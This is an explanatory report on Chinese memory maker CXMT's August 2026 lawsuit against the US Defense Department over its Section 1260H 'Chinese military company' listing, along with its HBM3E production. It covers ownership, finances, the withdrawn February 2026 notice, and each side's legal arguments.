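# CXMT's lawsuit against the Pentagon and its production of HBM3E AI memory

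## What CXMT did in August 2026, and the background

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest maker of DRAM, the fast working memory in computers, phones and servers. On 28 August 2026, it sued the US Department of Defense in the federal district court in Washington, asking to be removed from a Pentagon list of "Chinese military companies". On 31 August, the technology news site The Information reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. HBM3E is a stacked form of DRAM that sits beside the processors used to train and run AI models, and Chinese designers of these processors are short of it.

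CXMT's lawsuit against the Pentagon is a matter of court record. AsiaOne's *Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, lists four defendants: the department, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg, and Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary for industrial base policy. CXMT says it has no affiliation with the Chinese military and sells its chips for civilian and commercial use. The Pentagon declined to comment on the lawsuit.

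The evidence for the second event, CXMT's production of HBM3E, is thinner. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* called the production a milestone that could ease a key constraint on China's AI processors. The report relied on two unnamed people, according to Reuters' summary, *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* (2026). They also said that CXMT planned to expand output in 2027. Several Chinese chip designers, including Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, were testing the memory and might put it in products as early as that year. Reuters could not immediately reach CXMT, Cambricon or T-Head for comment.

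CXMT's lawsuit and the report of its HBM3E production both date from the last days of August, though people sometimes place them in September. In September, CXMT said that its fifth-generation DRAM platform had entered mass production, as reported in Evertiq's *China's CXMT says 5th-gen DRAM platform enters mass production* (2026). The lawsuit challenges CXMT's designation, the Pentagon's decision to put the company on its list, which people sometimes loosely call "sanctions". In American usage, that word normally means measures by the Treasury, which can freeze a company's assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. The Pentagon's designation has legal consequences, but it does not freeze assets or stop private American companies from buying CXMT's chips.

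### The company

CXMT began in 2016 in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province in eastern China, and still has its headquarters there. More than 400 suppliers and customers now operate around it, according to *China's leading memory chipmaker CXMT surges 466% after blockbuster IPO* (闫, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. English-language reports mostly use "CXMT" for two legal entities, the parent company ChangXin Technology, which trades in Shanghai, and its subsidiary ChangXin Memory, which is on the Pentagon's list.

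State-backed investors own part of CXMT. 李, in *长鑫科技上半年营收1503亿元，同比增873.6%，净利776亿大幅扭亏*, gave the main stakes at 30 June 2026. Two Hefei investment vehicles held 21.67% and 11.71%, the second phase of China's national chip investment fund held 8.73%, and Anhui province's investment group held 7.91%. Together the four held about half the company, or about 45% after counting the new shares sold in July. 李 called the ownership concentrated, since the ten largest holders had more than 70%. 黄 (2026), in *业绩炸裂，半年净赚776亿元！A股市值"一哥"长鑫科技，上市1个月股价大涨近6倍*, a Chinese newspaper report on the same half-year results, described it as fairly dispersed and noted that the company has no controlling shareholder. Both are fair readings of the same table. The ownership matters for the lawsuit because CXMT's ties to the Chinese state are in dispute there.

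Alibaba's cloud business held a further 3.85%. Besides testing the HBM3E through T-Head, Alibaba filed its own suit in June 2026 over the same Pentagon list.

CXMT's shares began trading on 27 July 2026 on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. Li (2026) reported in *CXMT becomes China's most valuable A-share company after $8.6 billion IPO* that the company sold 6.688 billion shares at 8.66 yuan each, raising 57.92 billion yuan ($8.6 billion). 闫 gave expected proceeds of more than 66 billion yuan. The higher figure may include an over-allotment option, which lets underwriters sell extra shares when demand is strong, because the gap of about 15% is the usual size of such an option. The shares closed their first day at 49 yuan, 466% above the offer price, making CXMT the most valuable company on China's mainland exchanges.

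Even the lower sum was nearly twice what CXMT had earmarked for its investment projects, according to *China's CXMT valued at US$85 billion in record Shanghai IPO* (Liu, 2026). Those projects cover research and upgrades to production lines and DRAM technology. Li pointed out that none is a standalone HBM project. Investors were therefore investing mainly in ordinary DRAM, with HBM as a possible extra.

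CXMT published its half-year results on the day it sued. Revenue from January to June 2026 was 150.3 billion yuan (about $22 billion), up 874% from 15.4 billion a year earlier. The company made a profit of 77.6 billion yuan, more than half of revenue, after a loss of 2.3 billion a year earlier. CXMT attributed this mainly to a worldwide DRAM shortage, which had pushed prices up sharply, and warned that prices could not keep rising at that rate. Growing output also helped, but a gross margin of 85% looks much more like the effect of price than of volume. HBM3E can have contributed almost nothing, because CXMT was still producing it only in small quantities two months after the half-year ended.

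CXMT told investors in its results that the Pentagon's listing would have no material adverse effect on its daily operations, 黄 reported. But in a statement to Reuters about the lawsuit, carried by The Standard, the company said it had "continuously suffered reputational and commercial harm" since January 2025. Both statements can be true. A company whose revenue has grown almost tenfold can lose business abroad without its shareholders feeling it, and CXMT hopes to enter the US market in the long run. Government lawyers will probably still quote the statement to investors.

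### DRAM and HBM

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) holds the data that a processor is working on. It stores each bit as a tiny electric charge. The charge leaks, so the memory has to renew it many times a second, and it loses everything when the power goes off. Manufacturers build the circuits on silicon wafers and cut each wafer into pieces called dies. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States have long dominated the business, and CXMT ranks fourth. The research firm Counterpoint put CXMT's share of global DRAM revenue at 10% in the second quarter of 2026 (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). Another firm, Omdia, put it at 7.67% in the last quarter of 2025 (Ma and Tao, 2026, *CXMT debuts with record A-share IPO*). The two firms may count differently, so the gap between the figures is only a rough guide to CXMT's growth.

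High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of DRAM dies stacked and wired together vertically. The stack sits beside the processor in the same package. Its advantage is its wide connection. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data lines and can move about a terabyte per second, while an ordinary server memory module has 64 and moves about 50 gigabytes per second. AI accelerators, the processors built to train or run AI models, need that width because a large model consists of billions of numbers, far too many to keep on the processor itself. To produce each new piece of text, the accelerator has to fetch a large share of those numbers from memory. If they arrive slowly, the arithmetic units sit idle. A country that can make good processors but cannot get HBM therefore ends up with slow accelerators, or with fewer of them.

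HBM3E is the generation of HBM between HBM3 and HBM4. Fewer companies sell HBM than sell DRAM as a whole. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix took 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, which is all of it after allowing for rounding. In December 2024 the United States tightened its export controls on some advanced HBM bound for China. Chinese companies have since looked for it through unofficial channels, sometimes at several times the price, according to Reuters' sources, as relayed by Popa.

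### The 1260H list

Section 1260H of a US defence law for 2021 requires the Pentagon to publish an annual list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. Besides arms makers, the law covers companies with certain ties to named Chinese state bodies and companies that contribute to China's defence industry in particular ways. The list grew from 134 companies in January 2025 to 188 in June 2026, according to *CXMT's lawsuit pushes back against groundless US tech bullying* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. It now includes carmakers, internet companies and biotechnology firms.

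The Pentagon cannot contract directly with a company on the 1260H list, and further restrictions could follow from June 2027. Customers, banks and suppliers may also avoid listed companies, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026). The 1260H list is separate from the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names companies that need a licence to receive US technology. Removal from the 1260H list would not by itself give CXMT new access to American chipmaking equipment.

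### Dates, and the latest news

The account of the steps before the lawsuit comes from CXMT's complaint, except for the exact date in June, which comes from the company's half-year report.

- January 2025: the Pentagon designates CXMT a Chinese military company.
- February 2026: the Pentagon publishes a notice that would remove CXMT from the list, and withdraws it the same day.
- 8 June 2026: the Pentagon issues an updated list, with CXMT still on it.
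- 27 July 2026: CXMT's shares start trading in Shanghai.
- 28 August 2026: CXMT publishes its first-half results and sues.
- 31 August 2026: The Information reports small-scale production of HBM3E.
- 21 September 2026: Evertiq reports that CXMT's fifth-generation DRAM platform is in mass production.
- 28 October 2026: Reuters reports that CXMT has sent out HBM3E samples and expects limited production within two months.
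- 7 December 2026: the news site EconoTimes describes limited HBM3E production as under way.

Press reports on the lawsuit date from its first few days, before any hearing or ruling. Later filings may have advanced the case.

According to the August report, CXMT had "begun" making HBM3E, but according to the October report, it was still about to begin. Most likely, the August report described trial output for customers to test, and the October one described the first production meant for sale. Reuters' sources in October also said that most of the units CXMT made were unusable, which would explain a slow start.

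EconoTimes' December article, *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026), adds little. It gives no source for its claim that limited production has started, and its production figures are the ones Reuters published in October. It also dates the samples for T-Head and Cambricon to October, although The Information reported that both companies were testing the memory in August. Limited production by early December would fit the schedule Reuters reported, but the claim needs a better source. The article gives CXMT's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 as 269 billion yuan, which would make the third quarter its largest yet.

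The lawsuit is about whether the designation is lawful, which is a separate question from how much CXMT's HBM3E memory matters. Mark Shi, a compliance lawyer in Shanghai, said in *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026) that the case would test whether broad ties to China's industry ministry or its state-asset regulator are enough to label a company as linked to the military. HBM3E has little bearing on that question, because the Pentagon relisted CXMT twelve weeks before The Information's report. The memory's importance depends on how much of it CXMT can make, how good it is, and whether it gives China noticeably more AI computing power, none of which a judge's ruling would settle.

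## The Pentagon's case for listing CXMT

The Pentagon designated CXMT in June 2026 for its ties to certain civilian arms of the Chinese state, a ground the law has allowed since December 2024. The designation could therefore be lawful even if CXMT has no affiliation with the Chinese military, as it says, and has never sold the army a chip. The Pentagon does not comment on pending lawsuits, so this account of its case relies on the text of the law, the reasons it published in June, and its arguments in court against other Chinese companies.

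### The legal test

Section 1260H requires the Pentagon to keep publishing its list until the end of 2030. In a ruling on Hesai, a Chinese maker of lidar (laser sensors for cars and robots), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) said the Pentagon may list a company if it "concludes" that the company meets the law's criteria. This wording helps the government because a judge reviews the Pentagon's conclusion rather than deciding the question anew.

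To be listed, a company must operate in the United States, directly or indirectly. In June the Pentagon stated in a single sentence, without details, that every company on the list does. It also dropped ten companies that month because they do not operate in the United States, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026). This requirement is the least explained part of the case for listing CXMT. CXMT hopes to enter the American market in the long run, so it presumably has little business there now. The government may have to argue that CXMT operates there indirectly, for instance because products sold in America contain its memory. Pan and Dey's (2026) Reuters report on the complaint mentions no objection from CXMT on this point.

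The company must also provide commercial services, or manufacture, produce or export something. CXMT plainly does.

Finally, the company must qualify by one of two routes. One is through ties to the Chinese state. This route covers a company that a named state body owns or controls, directly or indirectly, or that acts as such a body's agent. It also covers a company "affiliated with" one of these bodies, which the law defines as "in close formal or informal association". The bodies include the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the police and security forces, the Ministry of State Security, and SASTIND, which regulates China's defence industry. They also include two bodies whose work is mainly civilian: the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and SASAC, the commission that supervises state-owned companies.

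The fusion route takes its name from military-civil fusion, China's policy of having civilian industry and the armed forces share technology and resources. It covers companies that qualify as a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". The law lists several ways to qualify, including being affiliated with MIIT, knowingly receiving state help connected with military planning, having premises in a military-civil fusion enterprise zone, and holding a licence for military production.

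### How the law came to cover civilian bodies

Listing companies for ties to civilian ministries is older than Section 1260H. Han Kun (2025), a Chinese law firm, traced it to Section 1237 of the defence law for 1999, which covered companies owned or controlled by the PLA or a Chinese government ministry, and companies "affiliated with" either. The Pentagon published its first list under Section 1237 two decades later, in June 2020. It eventually named 44 companies, some of which sued and won.

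Congress replaced this scheme for 2021 with Section 1260H, which narrowed the state-ties route. The Pentagon had to show ownership, control or agency, and the body behind the company had to be the PLA or another organisation under the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party organ that commands the armed forces. The amendment of December 2024 undid both limits by adding "affiliated with" to the state-ties route and MIIT and SASAC to the bodies that count. The Pentagon now uses this route for dozens of companies based on MIIT and SASAC ties alone. The test must therefore be broader than the one in Morrison Foerster's summary, which still describes the route as one for companies connected to the army and the Commission.

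Even before the change, the Pentagon could list many companies with ties to MIIT, because affiliation with the ministry already made a company a military-civil fusion contributor. The change lets the Pentagon rely on the MIIT tie without also defending the claim that the company contributes to China's defence industry. The law firm White & Case reported that the court in the case of the drone maker DJI found the key provisions of the older and newer versions of the law "essentially the same". But the court upheld DJI's listing as a military-civil fusion contributor, so its remark has little bearing on the Pentagon's case against CXMT, which relies on state ties.

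Congress took a much larger step when it added SASAC to the law by name. SASAC holds the state's shares in the biggest central state-owned companies, in industries from shipping to telephones. In June the Pentagon designated China Telecom and China Three Gorges, which runs hydroelectric dams, solely because SASAC owns and controls them. The government will argue that a court should not disregard what Congress wrote.

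### The finding of June 2026

The Pentagon gave its reasons for listing each company in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies*. Its only finding on CXMT is that the company is "directly affiliated with MIIT and indirectly affiliated with SASAC and MIIT". The notice contains no finding that a state body owns or controls CXMT, that CXMT has a tie to the PLA, or that it is a military-civil fusion contributor. The table compares this with the notice's findings on four other companies.

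| Company | State ties | Military-civil fusion contributor? |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT (memory) | Directly affiliated with MIIT; indirectly affiliated with SASAC and MIIT | No finding |
| Alibaba (internet) | Indirectly affiliated with SASAC | Yes, because affiliated with MIIT |
| Huawei (telecoms, chips) | Directly affiliated with MIIT; indirectly affiliated with SASAC | No finding |
| YMTC (memory) | Indirectly owned by SASAC; indirectly affiliated with MIIT and SASTIND | No finding |
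| Hesai (lidar) | Directly affiliated with MIIT; indirectly affiliated with SASAC and the PLA | Yes, for a state award, its MIIT affiliation and its location in a fusion zone |

Fewer than half of the companies on the list have both findings. The notice has about 80 main entries, not counting subsidiaries. Of these, 44 rest on state ties alone, 32 have both findings and four rest on the fusion route alone. Notebookcheck's *Pentagon faces CXMT lawsuit over 'incorrect' military label* emphasised CXMT's missing second finding and wrongly described most listed companies as having both. CXMT's entry is unusual because it rests purely on affiliation with MIIT or SASAC, without a fusion finding. Only three other companies are listed on that basis: Huawei, the battery maker CATL, and Quectel, which makes wireless modules. Most of the 44 companies listed for state ties alone have SASAC as an owner,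 or have some tie to the army, the security forces or the defence-industry regulator.

The Pentagon found both Alibaba and CXMT affiliated with SASAC and MIIT, so its two findings against Alibaba don't rest on more affiliations than it found for CXMT. It used Alibaba's MIIT tie for the military-civil fusion route, but used both of CXMT's ties for the state-ties route. On paper, the Pentagon could have called CXMT a military-civil fusion contributor on the facts it had already found, and it has not explained why it didn't.

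Leaving out a fusion finding may make the designation easier to defend. The government needs evidence that CXMT is closely associated with either MIIT or SASAC, whereas a fusion finding might have required it to show that CXMT contributes something to China's defence industry. But the government has no other ground to rely on if that evidence falls short. American courts generally judge an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time, so government lawyers probably cannot defend the June designation by arguing fusion now. The Pentagon could still issue a new designation on wider grounds.

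### The earlier ground

The Pentagon seems to have had a different reason for adding CXMT to the list in January 2025. The public account of that reason comes from CXMT's complaint. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting*, the Pentagon originally relied on a "military grade" argument, apparently meaning that CXMT's chips met a standard suited to military equipment. CXMT replies that its chips follow the ordinary civilian specifications of JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards. The June finding is instead about the company's connections and does not mention the chips.

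Timing may partly explain why the Pentagon changed its argument. Congress amended the law only weeks before the January list came out, and the Pentagon may have built its file on CXMT under the old version. Under that version, a tie to MIIT counted only towards the fusion route, where evidence of military usefulness would have helped. By June 2026 the Pentagon could rely on the amended law and drop the harder argument. This is a guess, but it would make the change look less like a search for any reason to list CXMT.

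The Pentagon's January file may also have contained more than the argument CXMT's lawyers attacked. The same January list included YMTC (Yangtze Memory Technologies), China's main maker of flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. Scarcella reported for Reuters that YMTC's lawsuit accuses the Pentagon of using outdated and inaccurate information to tie it to MIIT. So the Pentagon was already relying on MIIT ties for YMTC, and could have done so for CXMT.

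The withdrawn notice of February 2026 is harder for the government to explain. The notice, which Notebookcheck dates to 13 February, would have removed both CXMT and YMTC from the list. In the passage Wccftech reproduced, the Deputy Secretary of Defense had "determined" that they should be removed. Four months later, the Deputy Secretary determined that both belonged on the list. The Pentagon has never said publicly why it changed its position, though government lawyers can argue that it withdrew the notice within hours and was free to reconsider.

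The government's case is stronger on procedure. Under the June notice, any listed company can ask for reconsideration and send evidence that the listing lacks a basis or that circumstances have changed. CXMT says it spent more than a year giving the Pentagon information, which makes it harder for the company to argue that it had no chance to be heard.

### Evidence of CXMT's state ties

The Pentagon did not publish the evidence for the conclusion in its June sentence. The evidence should be in the administrative record, the file of documents behind the decision, which the government normally has to produce once a company sues. Some of it may be classified, since the law requires publication only of the unclassified part of the list.

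Ownership is the best public evidence for the Pentagon's case. State-backed investors own about half of CXMT's parent company, and their ties to the listed subsidiary run through that parent, which would explain the word "indirectly".

But the law refers to the national SASAC, which answers to the State Council, China's cabinet. Three of CXMT's four main state-backed shareholders belong to a city or a province, and local governments have their own state-asset commissions. This probably explains why the Pentagon found CXMT only "affiliated" with SASAC, but found SASAC to be an indirect owner of YMTC and of the chip manufacturer SMIC. To link Hefei's shares to the national SASAC, the US government has to argue that local commissions work under the national one's guidance and that this amounts to a close association. The argument is reasonable, though a court could find the connection too indirect.

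The national chip fund, often called the Big Fund, links CXMT to MIIT more directly. MIIT helped set up the fund's first phase in 2014, and the second phase holds a minority stake in CXMT's parent. That stake is a modest link on its own but looks more substantial alongside the local shareholders. The Pentagon asked judges to weigh evidence this way in the Hesai case, arguing that the company had failed to appreciate the "combined weight" of all the evidence, according to Trade Law Daily's *DOD Backs Designation of Lidar Firm as Chinese Military Company* (2025).

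The strongest claim in the June finding is that CXMT is *directly* affiliated with MIIT, and it has the least public evidence behind it. For many other companies, the notice cites the MIIT titles "Little Giant", given to promising specialist manufacturers, and "Single Champion", given to leaders in a single product. The Pentagon treats these titles as state help connected with military planning. In DJI's case, White & Case reported, the court pointed to a similar honour, the title of National Enterprise Technology Center, which China's economic planning agency awards. The notice attributes no such award to CXMT. As China's largest DRAM maker, CXMT very likely deals with the ministry responsible for its industry through research projects, standards work or subsidies, and the record may document some of this. The judge will have to decide whether such dealings make a company "affiliated".

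### Military uses, and pressure from Congress

The Pentagon has made a broader argument against YMTC, whose case is months ahead of CXMT's. It listed YMTC in January 2024 and again in January 2025, and the company sued on 5 December 2025, according to Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker Sues Pentagon Over Military Designation* (2025). In April 2026 YMTC told the judge that it designs its products only for civilian commercial and industrial use. The government replied in May that it had "substantial" evidence for the listing because the products have military applications, according to Law360's *YANGTZE MEMORY TECHNOLOGIES COMPANY, LTD. v. U.S. DEPARTMENT OF DEFENSE et al* (2026).

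The same could be said of CXMT. Modern weapons, radars and command systems all contain computers, and computers need DRAM. Tom's Hardware accepted that CXMT memory "can certainly be found" in systems the PLA uses, but denied that this makes CXMT a supplier to the army. If military usefulness were reason enough for designation, however, every memory maker in the world would qualify. The June notice also does not give it as a reason for listing either CXMT or YMTC. The government may still use it to show the judge why Congress would care about a memory maker's ties to the state, but it has to defend the notice's sentence about MIIT and SASAC.

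Supporters of the listing go further than the Pentagon did. Sobolik, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, argued that CXMT and YMTC both take part in military-civil fusion and bring espionage risks into American defence supply chains. In June, the Pentagon made no finding that either company takes part in military-civil fusion.

In December 2025 nine committee and subcommittee chairmen, Moolenaar, Scott and colleagues (2025), urged Hegseth to add companies in fields from biotechnology to batteries to the Pentagon's list, so that American taxpayers' money would not support China's military industry. They did not name CXMT, which was already listed, but their description of Hua Hong, a maker of older types of chip, would almost fit it. They cited a direct investment by the second phase of the Big Fund, ownership links to listed companies, and the wide use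 of such chips in industrial, automotive, aerospace and defence systems. The June list includes several companies from their letter, among them the robot maker Unitree and the display maker BOE, but not Hua Hong or the other two chip-sector companies they named, Shennan Circuits and Kingsemi. The Pentagon has evidently not treated Big Fund money as enough by itself to justify a listing.

*Китайская память пошла против Пентагона* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 a group of senators demanded that Apple keep CXMT and YMTC memory out of all its devices. They worried that large Western orders would help both companies expand production and pay for the next generations of memory. This is probably the real reason many in Washington want CXMT on the list, and it is a serious one. But Section 1260H has no criterion for merely becoming a strong competitor, so in court the government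 will have to prove CXMT's ties to MIIT and SASAC.

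## CXMT's case against the listing

CXMT argues that the Pentagon listed it without evidence, an adequate explanation or a fair procedure. A court could set the designation aside for any one of these failings.

CXMT wants the court to overturn its designation and remove it from the 1260H list. It is suing the Defense Department and three officials, including Feinberg, who as Deputy Secretary decides which companies go on the list. The Reuters report in The Standard is the fullest public account of the complaint, though it quotes only a few sentences. It mentions no request for a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the designation while the case is decided. CXMT argues that the Pentagon's "determinations" have no basis in the facts, the law or "reasoned decision-making". The plural suggests that the company is challenging both the original January 2025 listing and the June 2026 one.

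### The evidence

To support its claim that its DRAM is an ordinary civilian product, CXMT points out that the chips follow JEDEC standards. JEDEC publishes a specification for each type of memory, such as DDR5 for computers and LPDDR5X for phones, covering details like voltages, timings and connections. Any manufacturer can build chips to these specifications, and they will work in equipment designed for that type of memory. Makers of military electronics often have further requirements, such as resistance to extreme temperatures or radiation.

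Tom's Hardware called the reported "military grade" argument "remarkably weak-looking". Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron sell memory built to the same standards as CXMT's, so following those standards can't be a sign of military purpose.

Reports about CXMT's customers also fit the company's description of itself. Its newest phone memory goes into Xiaomi handsets, according to Global Times. Apple has been testing CXMT's chips for devices sold in China, according to TNW's *Chinese memory maker CXMT sues Pentagon to get off US list*. TechSpot's *Chip manufacturer CXMT asks Pentagon to remove it from list* (2026) reported that a few manufacturers build CXMT chips into their own memory modules because the established brands have become so expensive. This is what one would expect of a company selling a mass-market product, though it doesn't rule out a military customer.

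The Pentagon based its June designation on CXMT's ties to MIIT and SASAC, however, so the company also has to challenge that finding. Notebookcheck reported that CXMT objects to being designated for affiliation alone, without proof of military use. CXMT's reference to "applicable law" suggests it also accuses the Pentagon of misreading Section 1260H.

CXMT could make a serious argument from the word "close" in the law's definition of affiliation. Any large Chinese chipmaker has to deal with MIIT. If such routine dealings counted as a close association, the Pentagon could list almost every large Chinese chipmaker that operates in the United States, and the word "close" would add nothing. American judges try not to read laws in ways that make some of their words pointless. On this argument, the Pentagon needs evidence of a tie to MIIT beyond the industry's routine dealings.

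### The missing explanation

In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a federal agency must examine the relevant evidence and explain how the facts led to its decision. A court can set aside a decision that fails this test as arbitrary and capricious.

The Pentagon devotes one sentence to CXMT in the Federal Register. It cites both a direct and an indirect affiliation with MIIT there, but does not specify whether either is a research grant, a shareholding, a seat on a committee or something else.

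CXMT was not singled out for this treatment. Before 2026 the Pentagon published no reasons for its listings, according to DLA Piper's *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026). A judge will also look beyond the published sentence to the administrative record, which may contain a fuller explanation. If it does, CXMT will have to rely more on the Pentagon's unexplained change of position between February and June.

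### The notice of February 2026

On the morning of 13 February 2026, a new version of the 1260H list appeared on the Federal Register's website for public inspection, which lets anyone read a government notice before its official publication. The new version removed CXMT and YMTC and added Alibaba, Baidu, the carmaker BYD, the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec and the lidar maker RoboSense.

The notice stayed up for about an hour, Martina and Alper reported for Reuters that day. The Pentagon then asked the Federal Register to take it down and not publish it. Michael Kremlacek, acting director of the Pentagon's privacy, civil liberties and transparency directorate, sent the request in a letter, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that he gave no reason. The Federal Register said only, in an added note, that the request had arrived after the document went on public inspection. A Pentagon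 spokesperson declined to comment, according to *Chinese Company Names Suddenly 'Withdrawn' From Federal US Government List* (2026).

CXMT says the Pentagon withdrew the notice the same day. But the notice reappeared on the website on the morning of 14 February, largely unchanged, and disappeared again that evening, according to Caixin Global's *Pentagon Retracts Chinese Military Companies List Twice in Two Days* (2026). Caixin Global counted this as a second withdrawal. It may have been just a quirk of how the website displays withdrawn documents, since the other reports describe only one letter.

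The list that the Pentagon issued in June was almost the same as the February version. DLA Piper called the continued listing of CXMT and YMTC the "sole notable difference", and WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List of Chinese Military* (2026) called it the principal one. The Washington Times counted 12 removals in the February version and the June notice has ten, which is consistent with those two companies staying on the list.

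The Deputy Secretary's determinations of February and June contradict each other, which is the most awkward part of the case for the Pentagon. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency may change its mind but must show that it knows it is doing so and give good reasons. The agency must explain itself more fully when its new decision rests on factual findings that contradict its earlier ones. The June notice does not mention the February one, and CXMT's ties to MIIT and SASAC are unlikely to have changed much in the four months between the two determinations. A judge will therefore want to know what the Pentagon learned or came to see differently.

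Government lawyers could reply that the Pentagon never officially published the February notice, so there was no earlier decision to explain. *Humane Society v. Department of Agriculture* (2022) makes that argument harder to make. In that case, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the department could not withdraw a finished rule from public inspection without first asking for public comment. The case was about a regulation, and a judge might treat a list of companies differently. Even if the February notice had no legal force, though, it is evidence that the official responsible for the list had concluded that CXMT should not be on it.

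### Why the Pentagon changed its mind

News reports only partly explain the withdrawal. Kuo (2026), in *Weekly news roundup*, wrote that it was reportedly pending further review between government agencies. Haider (2026), in *Pentagon Adds Alibaba, BYD To Chinese Military List*, cited a Financial Times report that the release had been pushed back to the following week. The new list took almost four months to appear.

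Outside experts could only guess at what had happened. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters he hoped the removal of CXMT and YMTC had been an error. Eric Sayers of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, thought that other agencies had not yet signed off on some of the removals. He expected the new additions to stand and said some companies due for removal might stay on the list, as happened in June.

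Diplomacy is the other obvious explanation, though it may explain the delay better than the change. President Trump was expected in Beijing in April, and Reuters had reported the day before the notice that his administration had shelved several security measures aimed at China. By the time the June list came out, Trump had invited President Xi to make a return visit to Washington, Space War reported. But if the Pentagon had been trying to avoid offending Beijing, it would have had more reason to drop Alibaba, Baidu and BYD from the list, and it kept all three in June.

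Most likely, then, someone in the government objected to removing the two memory makers. Nobody outside the government knows who objected or why, and the reason could decide this part of the case. New evidence of CXMT's ties to MIIT would be a good reason for the reversal, but alarm at its growing share of the memory market would not, because market share is not a ground for listing.

### Due process

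CXMT also says that the Pentagon violated its right to due process, meaning fair treatment before the government makes a decision that harms it. The appeals court greatly strengthened this claim shortly before CXMT sued. It held in Hesai's case that, before listing a company, the Pentagon must show it the unclassified basis for the proposed designation and give it a meaningful chance to respond. The court was ruling on a redesignation, according to Morgan Lewis' *Section 1260H Listings, Affiliate Past Performance, and Best-Value Awards* (2026). CXMT's June listing was also a redesignation.

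The government will probably argue that CXMT could respond during the year or more in which it was sending the Pentagon information. That depends on what the Pentagon had told the company. If CXMT spent the year showing that its chips were not "military grade", and the Pentagon then relisted it for ties to MIIT and SASAC, the company had no chance to respond to the reason for its relisting. The February notice would have made this worse, because it gave CXMT good reason to think that the Pentagon had accepted its evidence.

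Press reports do not say whether the Pentagon gave CXMT its new grounds for the listing before June. If it did not, this is probably CXMT's best claim. The Pentagon's offer to reconsider listings would not make up for the lack of earlier notice, because a company can use that process only once it is on the list. The claim is much weaker if CXMT received the grounds before June and had time to reply.

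### The alleged harm

CXMT claims that the listing has harmed its reputation and business, but published accounts of the lawsuit mention no lost customer or contract and give no figure for the damage. TNW explained the decision to sue by the listing's possible consequences, since many people see a 1260H listing as a step towards the Entity List and a warning to investors.

The warning has not put off investors in Shanghai. Seventeen days after its shares began trading, CXMT overtook the internet company Tencent to become China's most valuable listed company, at about 3.54 trillion yuan.

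The evidence of harm abroad is better. When the February notice appeared, Zuhair wrote in *CXMT & YMTC Removed From Pentagon's 'Restricted Companies' List* that large PC makers were already talking to both companies about buying memory, but cautiously because of American restrictions. He thought removal from the list significantly improved CXMT's chances. This supports the claim that CXMT loses business because of the listing, although PC makers had to worry about future US rules too, and YMTC was also on the Entity List.

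CXMT may not need to prove large losses. In Hesai's case, the court found a right to a fair procedure because the listing damaged the company's reputation and excluded it from some Pentagon contracts and federal assistance. Both harms apply to CXMT. The size of its losses would matter more if it asked for a preliminary injunction, because it would have to show harm that a later victory could not repair.

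### Reaction in China

Reports on the lawsuit quote no Chinese official. The main public reaction from the state's side is an opinion piece in the party newspaper Global Times, published two days after CXMT sued. It called the listing an attempt to protect American dominance in technology under the pretext of national security. As evidence, it cited the list's spread into electric cars, medicine and AI, and Apple's interest in buying memory from a company the Pentagon calls military.

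Most of the piece is about trade rivalry and would be of little use in court. The newspaper comes closest to CXMT's legal case when it argues that arbitrarily listing companies and then reversing course damages the credibility of American institutions. It does not discuss CXMT's ties to MIIT or SASAC. It also argues that Chinese companies are learning to use American courts, and that this skill may matter more than the result of any one case. A party newspaper's support doesn't help a company trying to show its distance from the state, though it is not evidence of affiliation.

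### Weak points

The JEDEC argument doesn't rule out military use. Memory that follows a common standard is interchangeable, so an army can use CXMT's chips in ordinary computers and servers without a special version. It can also buy them through a distributor without CXMT knowing. CXMT's products could therefore be in military systems even if the company truthfully says that it designs nothing for military use. The Pentagon has made a similar point about YMTC's products.

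A bigger problem is that the state-ties route does not require any military use. A company that makes only civilian products could qualify if it were closely enough associated with MIIT. So even if CXMT proved that every chip it has sold went into a phone or a laptop, that would not disprove the June finding.

The same goes for CXMT's most prominent claim, that it has no affiliation with the Chinese military. CXMT will have to argue that its ties to MIIT and SASAC are too weak or indirect to count as "close". That will also be difficult, because the law covers informal associations as well as formal ones. CXMT cannot win this point just by showing that it has no contract with MIIT and no official title from it.

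## How courts have ruled on similar listings, and what that means for CXMT

Since 2021, at least five Chinese companies have fully or partly won a court ruling against a Pentagon listing. The judges mostly examined how the Pentagon had reached its decision, rather than whether the company had ties to the Chinese military. CXMT has a strong claim that the Pentagon should have shown it the evidence before relisting it. Its chance of overturning the finding that it is affiliated with MIIT is harder to judge, because the evidence is not public.

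### What the judge will review

The judge in CXMT's case will check whether the Pentagon gave the explanation that *State Farm* requires and whether substantial evidence supports its factual findings. The judge will not hold a trial on the company's links to the Chinese state.

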